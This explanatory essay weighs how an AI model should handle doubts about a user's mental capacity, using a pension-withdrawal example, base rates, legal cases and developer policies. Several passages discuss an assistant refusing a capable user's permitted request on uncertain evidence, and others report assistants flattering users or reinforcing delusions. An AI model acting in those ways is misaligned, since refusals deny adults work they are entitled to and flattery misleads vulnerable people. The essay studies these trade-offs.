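An assistant often does not know a user's race, but it can see how they write. The text-based system that misclassified about half of the healthy people from Somali, Chinese and South Asian communities in Yorkshire is an extreme example, but much smaller differences in error rates can matter. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of capable people who write in a second language and 0.1% of everyone else. If second-language writers make up 10% of capable users, they get more than half of the wrong flags.

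### When a doubt is strong enough to act on

An assistant could avoid all these harms by never acting on doubts about a user's capacity. If 0.07% of users lacked capacity, it would be right about 99.93% of them, but it would also help everyone in Carol's position empty their pension. A designer therefore has to decide how many wrong flags to accept to prevent one such case.

Let *p* be the probability that a user lacks capacity. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, where the assistant acts on its doubt about a capable user. C_FN is the cost of a false negative, where it does nothing about a user who lacks capacity. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × C_FN. Acting is better when

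*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If overriding a capable user's choice by refusing to write the letter does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the threshold for refusing is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If asking a capable user a gentle question does a hundredth as much harm as a miss, the threshold for asking is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

If the model's flag is the only information the assistant has about a user, *p* is the PPV. At a base rate of 0.07%, the PPV is 0.65%, which is too low to justify even the question. At a base rate of one in 300, it is 3%, which justifies the question but not the override. Among healthy older people, it is 21%, just above the threshold for an override.

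A stricter model might do better. The table covers 100,000 users, 70 of whom lack capacity. The original model has the same error rates as before. The stricter model catches only half of the people who lack capacity, but it wrongly flags 0.1% of capable users. A false positive has a weight of 1 in both the override and question columns. A miss has a weight of 4 in the override column and 100 in the question column.

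| | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Total cost, override | Total cost, gentle question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 70 | 0 | 280 | 7,000 |
| Strict model | 35 | 100 | 240 | 3,600 |
| Original model | 4 | 9,993 | about 10,000 | about 10,400 |

If the errors are this harmful, using the original model is worse than doing nothing. The strict model is slightly better than doing nothing if the assistant overrides people, and much better if the assistant only asks a question. But a model this strict may be hard to build. The system tested on emergency patients in Boston caught only 28% of those who lacked capacity and still wrongly flagged 5% of those who had it.

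An assistant usually knows more about a user than whether a model flagged them. If the base rate of incapacity is 0.07%, a 20% probability that a user lacks capacity requires evidence that is about 360 times as common among people who lack it as among people who have it. For a 1% probability, the ratio is only about 14.

Four nights without sleep and a plan to cash in a whole pension might justify asking a question, though nobody has measured how often capable people report the same things. Carol's statement that she has "been shown how it turns out" is stronger evidence, but any claim that it is 360 times as common among people who lack capacity would be a guess.

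The weights given to each error are guesses too, and it is easy to set the weight of a miss too high. It should include only harm the assistant could have prevented. If a refusal would stop only one person in five from cashing in their pension, because the others would write their own letters, the weight of a miss falls from 4 to 0.8, and the threshold for an override rises from 20% to about 56%. Asking the user a question may directly prevent even less harm, but the answer can greatly change the estimate of *p*, and the formula leaves out the value of that information.

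OpenAI chose to accept more false positives when predicting age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the company defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about a user's age. This makes some sense when a wrongly flagged adult loses access to some content until they take a selfie. The presumption of capacity requires the opposite default, which is to treat users as capable when their capacity is uncertain.

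The Mental Capacity Act's standard of proof, more likely than not, amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is what the formula gives when both errors are equally bad. An override at 20% looks hard to defend, since four out of five people at that threshold would be capable. One could argue that refusing to write a letter takes away much less than a formal finding of incapacity. Someone who puts more weight on an adult's right to make their own mistakes could set C_FP higher. If overriding a capable user were three times as bad as missing an incapable one, the threshold would be 75%.

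Developers may not weigh these harms impartially. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes how a California court combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. A capable user who did not get help with a letter is much less likely to sue, which gives developers a reason to set the threshold for flagging too low.

User ratings may push developers the other way. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Carol would probably rate an assistant that praised her sauna higher than one that asked what she would live on at 70.

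## What an assistant can do when it doubts a user's capacity

An assistant that doubts a user's capacity can try several other responses before it considers refusing to help. The table lists five responses, from least to most intrusive. The more a response would burden a capable user, the more likely incapacity should be before the assistant tries it.

| Response | Cost to a capable user | Gain for a user who lacks capacity | Evidence the assistant needs |
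|---|---|---|---|
| Give clearer information | A few extra sentences to read | May restore understanding, but does little for a delusion | None, if the decision is large and hard to undo |
| Ask a teach-back question | A minute's effort and perhaps some irritation | May reveal the problem, to the user as well as the assistant | One relevant sign, such as four nights without sleep |
| Suggest a delay or a trusted person | A missed deadline, or the feeling of being patronised | Time to recover, and someone who can see how they are | A worrying answer that a follow-up question has not explained |
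| Withhold help with one irreversible step | Lost help and an insult | An obstacle, unless they get the help elsewhere | Incapacity is more likely than not |
| Alert a human | Lost privacy, and perhaps lasting doubts about their ability | Someone who can intervene | Strong evidence of incapacity, and serious harm that is close |

The last column is a proposal, and a designer who cares more about autonomy would require stronger evidence in every row. An assistant should normally start at the top of the table, because a user's reaction to new information or a question helps show whether further steps are justified.

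### The pension case, continued

Suppose Martin has asked only which form to fill in. The assistant can name the form and mention the tax he would save by splitting the withdrawal. It can also draft a letter for each option, so the cheaper one is just as easy to choose. If Martin already knew about the tax, he has lost a few seconds. Anyone might have missed the saving, so the assistant can do all this without doubting Martin's capacity.

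Carol gains little from the same information. She already has the tax right, and her difficulty is in believing that her business could fail.

Teach-back questions are more useful for telling the two users apart. Martin's answers got full marks for every ability, so the assistant writes his letters. It can still point out that he hasn't mentioned any customers, since it can give an honest opinion of his plan without questioning his right to pursue it.

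Carol got a 0 for appreciation because she said she had "been shown" how the business turns out, so the assistant asks who showed her. If she names her accountant, most of the doubt disappears. Suppose instead that she writes, "Nobody had to. It came to me on the second night, and every number I've seen since has been part of it."

The assistant now has a good reason to suggest a delay. It could write, "I don't think any business is certain to work, and I'm worried about how little you've slept. Could the form wait until next week? I'd also suggest talking to someone you trust who has no money in this." The assistant disagrees with Carol openly but doesn't tell her she is ill, because it doesn't know whether she is.

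A week's delay does Carol very little harm unless she has a deadline, so the assistant should ask about one. How much the delay helps depends on why she isn't sleeping. The parent of a newborn might think more clearly after two good nights, but a manic episode can last for weeks or months. If Carol is manic, involving someone she trusts probably matters more than the delay, because a person like her sister could see the state she is in and help her get to a doctor.

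Carol should choose this person herself, because the assistant cannot tell a supportive sister from one who wants the money. A business partner is a poor choice even if Carol trusts him completely. The assistant could also suggest a free appointment with Pension Wise, a UK public guidance service for people aged 50 or over. This would be useful to Martin too, so suggesting it doesn't imply doubt about the user's capacity.

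### Withholding one step, or telling someone

Carol may reply that she wants the letter tonight. The assistant could decline to write it but keep talking with her about the tax, the business and her sleep. Continuing the conversation matters because Carol can phone the provider in the morning. The assistant should tell her plainly what it won't do, and reconsider the request if she returns on another day.

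*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) compared three models' responses to a conversation in which a distressed 30-year-old asks which luxury item would make them look impressive. Claude 4.6 did not support the purchase in any of 100 sessions and asked roughly four questions per reply. GPT 5.4 supported it in 74 sessions and Grok 4.1 in 98, although both usually said that a bag would not solve the problem.

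Lee worries that people will take the part of a mixed reply that suits them, as Carol might if the assistant sent her a warning and a letter together. But the scoring penalizes a model for any recommendation that treats buying something as a solution, even though Lee accepts that struggling users are still entitled to information. Each session also repeated the same words at the setting that gives the least random variation, so 100 sessions are weak evidence of how the models would treat 100 different people. Lee suggests only a supportive reply with one brief cue that the distress may have another source, which is closer to giving clearer information than to refusing.

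Alerting someone would mean contacting Carol's sister or her pension provider. A general-purpose assistant normally can't contact either about a financial concern, but an assistant run by the provider could ask staff to phone Carol before paying out. The note to staff should report what she wrote and leave out any conclusion about her capacity. If the payment takes a few days, staff have time to call her, and nobody needs to tell her family without her agreement.

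Assistants may also fail to refer people when they should. *Sensing but not alerting* (Nouyed, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in how ChatGPT handled mental health concerns in simulated conversations about skin problems.

### Firm choices that are not the user's own

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) conclude that apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy, because someone under coercion may state a decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed their judgement to an AI system may be happy to have done so. They would look instead at whether the user had real alternatives, reasons of their own and the freedom to disagree.

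The conclusion goes a little too far, because if a firm, well-explained choice counted for nothing, no user could ever remove the doubt. But the questions are useful. Martin's reason for rejecting a loan is clearly his own, since his father lost a house. If he had only repeated his business partner's sales pitch, the assistant could ask whose idea it was to use the whole pension, and what would happen if Martin said no. These questions work only if Martin is free to answer honestly, and he may not be if his partner is reading the conversation.

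Sharma and colleagues found many examples of users outsourcing decisions in conversations on Claude.ai. Some users spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking what to say in romantic messages, and appeared to send the replies word for word. Others treated the assistant as an authority and asked its permission for basic decisions, including financial ones. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

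The most common type of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not see what users did afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for harm rather than counting bad decisions.

Many of these users would probably pass a capacity test. Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered when their beliefs are false, or when their judgements and actions do not fit their values, and this can happen to someone whose abilities are intact. They also accept that deferring to others is not harmful in itself. Martin could reasonably ask the assistant which withdrawal is better for tax. But if he asks whether to risk his retirement on a sauna, the assistant should find out what matters to him before it offers an opinion.

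Training on ratings of replies may not teach this habit. Developers often train assistants using a preference model, which scores possible replies. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply.

### Should an assistant judge capacity at all?

Some people think the assistant should respond only to the risk of the request. For example, emptying a pension is hard to undo whoever does it, so everyone who asks about it would get the same tax figures and the same suggestion to wait. The assistant would never rate anyone's capacity, which would avoid most of the problems with false positives and bias.

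The same request may be a reasonable gamble for Martin but a disaster for Carol. A rule strict enough to stop Carol would also stop Martin. Xu and colleagues add that blanket restrictions can push people towards less regulated systems. Rules for particular groups don't solve this either. One for users over 75 would restrict many capable people and miss Carol, who is 58.

A defender of this approach can reply that the assistant may respond to what Carol writes without assessing Carol herself. It can dispute her claim that the sauna cannot fail, just as it would dispute a wrong tax figure. Xu and colleagues propose something similar, though they would take the user's condition into account. They want the assistant to infer only what its reply requires. For example, it can see that it should not agree with a persecutory belief without deciding that the user has psychosis. This approach works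 well for information, questions and suggestions, but not for withholding the letter. If the assistant writes Martin's letter and refuses Carol's, it needs a reason that concerns Carol.

Others accept an AI's judgement about a person's capacity if it leads to a human assessment. MacIntyre and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI could sort patients into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity, so that doctors would know whom to assess more thoroughly. They did not expect it to replace human evaluators soon.

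Researchers have since built or proposed some of the parts, such as the Boston system for emergency patients and the reports for doctors that Allen and colleagues suggested. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* concerns a related kind of screening. But none of this work tested whether screening patients with a model improved decisions about their capacity.

Screening is poorly suited to consumer chat because usually nobody is available to assess the people it flags. If the assistant flags Carol and no clinician ever sees her, its suspicion takes the place of an assessment. Supporters can answer that screening belongs where staff already make such assessments, such as hospitals, or at least where someone can phone the customer, such as a pension provider. Even there, the human check could become a formality. MacIntyre and colleagues ask when a doctor should override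 a model that has usually been more accurate than ordinary clinical assessment, and a busy doctor might rarely do so.

A different approach is supported decision-making for everyone, which means helping people make their own decisions instead of deciding for them. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defended a strong version in 2014, arguing that states should not remove people's right to make legally recognised decisions because of a test of their mental abilities, and that such tests rest on the false assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be assessed. An assistant following this approach would not need to judge capacity, because it would explain the options to every user, ask what matters to them and offer to include someone they trust.

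The difficulty comes when support has not worked. The assistant has explained, asked its questions and suggested waiting, and Carol still wants the letter. The assistant must now decide whether to write it, and calling the process "support" does not settle that decision.

One reply is that the assistant should write the letter, because few users would reach this point and one evening of typed messages is too little evidence to override anyone's decision. This position is consistent and probably right for most requests, but it means accepting that some people will lose their pensions during an illness. It seems harder to defend if the assistant can submit the withdrawal itself, because Carol would then have no later step at which to change her mind.

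### Is failing to notice a breach of duty?

The opposite worry is that an assistant fails in a duty of care if it ignores obvious impairment. Elaine Shen and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for this in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026). They wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send to ChatGPT and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and structure.

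In August 2025, the researchers sent each message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it. The study's dataset shows that when the two ratings differed by one point, the researchers used the rating more favourable to ChatGPT.

With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for messages with psychotic content as for ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 12 to 54). With the paid GPT-5 version, they were about 8.5 times as high (3 to 24).

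Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the difference in rates. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were inappropriate, odds 26 times as high would mean that about 58% of replies to psychotic messages were. That is nearly 12 times the rate, which is still a serious failure. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, notes that people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, so they may have access only to the worst version.

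In an exploratory analysis, grandiose or disorganised messages were more likely than delusional ones to get inappropriate replies. This is worrying for someone like Carol, because grandiosity is common in mania and can look like the ordinary confidence of a person starting a business.

The study tested single messages, but many of the reported harms followed very long conversations. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that it may therefore underestimate the problem. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested five models with different amounts of the same escalating delusional conversation. 404 Media reports that the tests used up to 116 turns and that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores. Companies have released newer models since both studies, so the figures may not reflect the current size of the problem.

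Neither study shows that an assistant has a duty to judge capacity. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of a good reply to psychosis: recognising it, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and providing resources. An assistant could do all four for Carol without judging whether she has the capacity to decide to withdraw her pension.

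A legal duty to notice impairment could also make things worse by giving developers another reason to monitor users closely and flag too many of them. One answer is to limit the duty to signs already in the conversation. Carol told the assistant that she had not slept and that the plan came to her in the night, so the assistant would not have to look for other signs.

### Solicitors, chatbots and the law

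English solicitors have a roughly similar duty. In its guidance, the Law Society, their professional body, tells them to satisfy themselves about a client's capacity if they have any doubt that the client can give instructions. It also lists 25 signs that a client may be vulnerable, including stress, and tells solicitors to help such clients understand advice.

In July 2026, 39 Essex Chambers discussed a Court of Appeal case about how far these duties go. A small law firm represented a woman in a bitter divorce. Its first notes recorded that she had mental health issues, would need a good deal of support and had to watch her costs. A psychiatrist appointed during the divorce proceedings found that she had paranoid psychosis and that her allegations against her husband were part of a delusional system. The Family Court then declared that she lacked capacity to conduct the proceedings. By that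 time the firm had charged her £113,963, having originally estimated £43,500.

The woman's sister complained, and the Legal Ombudsman proposed compensation of £51,192.60. The firm challenged the decision, and a judge set aside the £15,692.60 that related to capacity. The Court of Appeal read the complaint more broadly and held that the ombudsman could rationally ask whether the woman was a vulnerable client who needed support, for example from her family, even if she had capacity.

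The case suggests that an assistant, like a solicitor, should respond to doubts about a person's capacity by finding out more and offering help, without first having to establish incapacity. But a solicitor may work with a client for months, can speak to her and her relatives, and answers to an ombudsman who handles complaints. An assistant may have only one evening of messages from Carol, so a duty not to ignore what she has written is more realistic than a duty to check her capacity as thoroughly as a solicitor would.

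The law on chatbots in the UK is much less developed. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis of four imagined cases. In one, a wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse. In another, an assistant mismanages a user's purchases and investments. The analysis found significant gaps in legal protection in all four cases.

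The UK had no law specifically about AI when Smakman wrote. An assistant sold for "wellbeing" would probably not count as a medical device, so the stricter rules for those devices would not apply. A user may have to prove that the developer fell below a standard of care, but nobody has clearly defined that standard for assistants. Data protection law would not entitle Carol to an account of how the assistant handled her particular conversation, so the failure would be hard to prove.

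Some places do require operators to detect a narrower problem. A 2025 New York law, for example, requires operators of AI companions to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. The law would not require an operator to check Carol's capacity to make a financial decision, because that is a different task from detecting that a user has expressed suicidal thoughts.

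### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules currently cover cases like Carol's in more detail than the law does. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices, even ones that may harm them. If someone decides on "a risky personal venture", Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

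This clearly supports writing Martin's letter. Carol's case is harder, because the passage does not settle what to do when someone may be unable to make the decision in question. According to other passages, Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing, how reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the people involved are, and take more care in consumer products because vulnerable people may use them. But it should not be condescending about users' ability to make informed decisions, or assume too much about what they "really" want.

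Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish harm that Claude causes directly from harm that a person freely chooses to bring about with its help. Drafting a letter for Carol to send would therefore be less serious than submitting the withdrawal for her. But if her illness means that sending the letter is not a free choice, the distinction protects her less than it seems to.

If Claude declines a task, it must say so and not secretly give a worse answer, but it does not have to explain why. Xu and colleagues would go further, letting users dispute the assistant's assessment and have their objections affect the outcome. Carol cannot dispute a reason she has not heard, so an assistant that withholds her letter should probably tell her why.

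Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that is not in the person's interest, might learn to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. They also accept that rules make sense when mistakes could do serious harm or judgement may be unreliable, and judging capacity seems to meet both conditions. A rule requiring the assistant to ask at least one open question before withholding anything would prevent some of the worst mistakes and still leave room for judgement.

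OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its goals include empowering users and preventing serious harm to them, which can conflict in Carol's case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* adds respect for users' freedom. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had updated the Model Spec to make some existing aims more explicit. Under these aims, models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and respect users' real-world relationships.

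Under these aims, the assistant would disagree with Carol's certainty and encourage her to talk to someone, but they do not cover whether it should write the letter. OpenAI also trains its models and measures their replies using detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which cover isolated delusions as well as emergencies. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 27% for the previous version.

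Clinicians agreed less about what makes a good reply. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the reliability depends on how many replies the clinicians approved, which OpenAI does not report. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician approved half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80%.

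Clinicians would probably disagree about Carol as well. Some would suggest a delay and then write the letter if she insisted, while others would refuse to write it that night.
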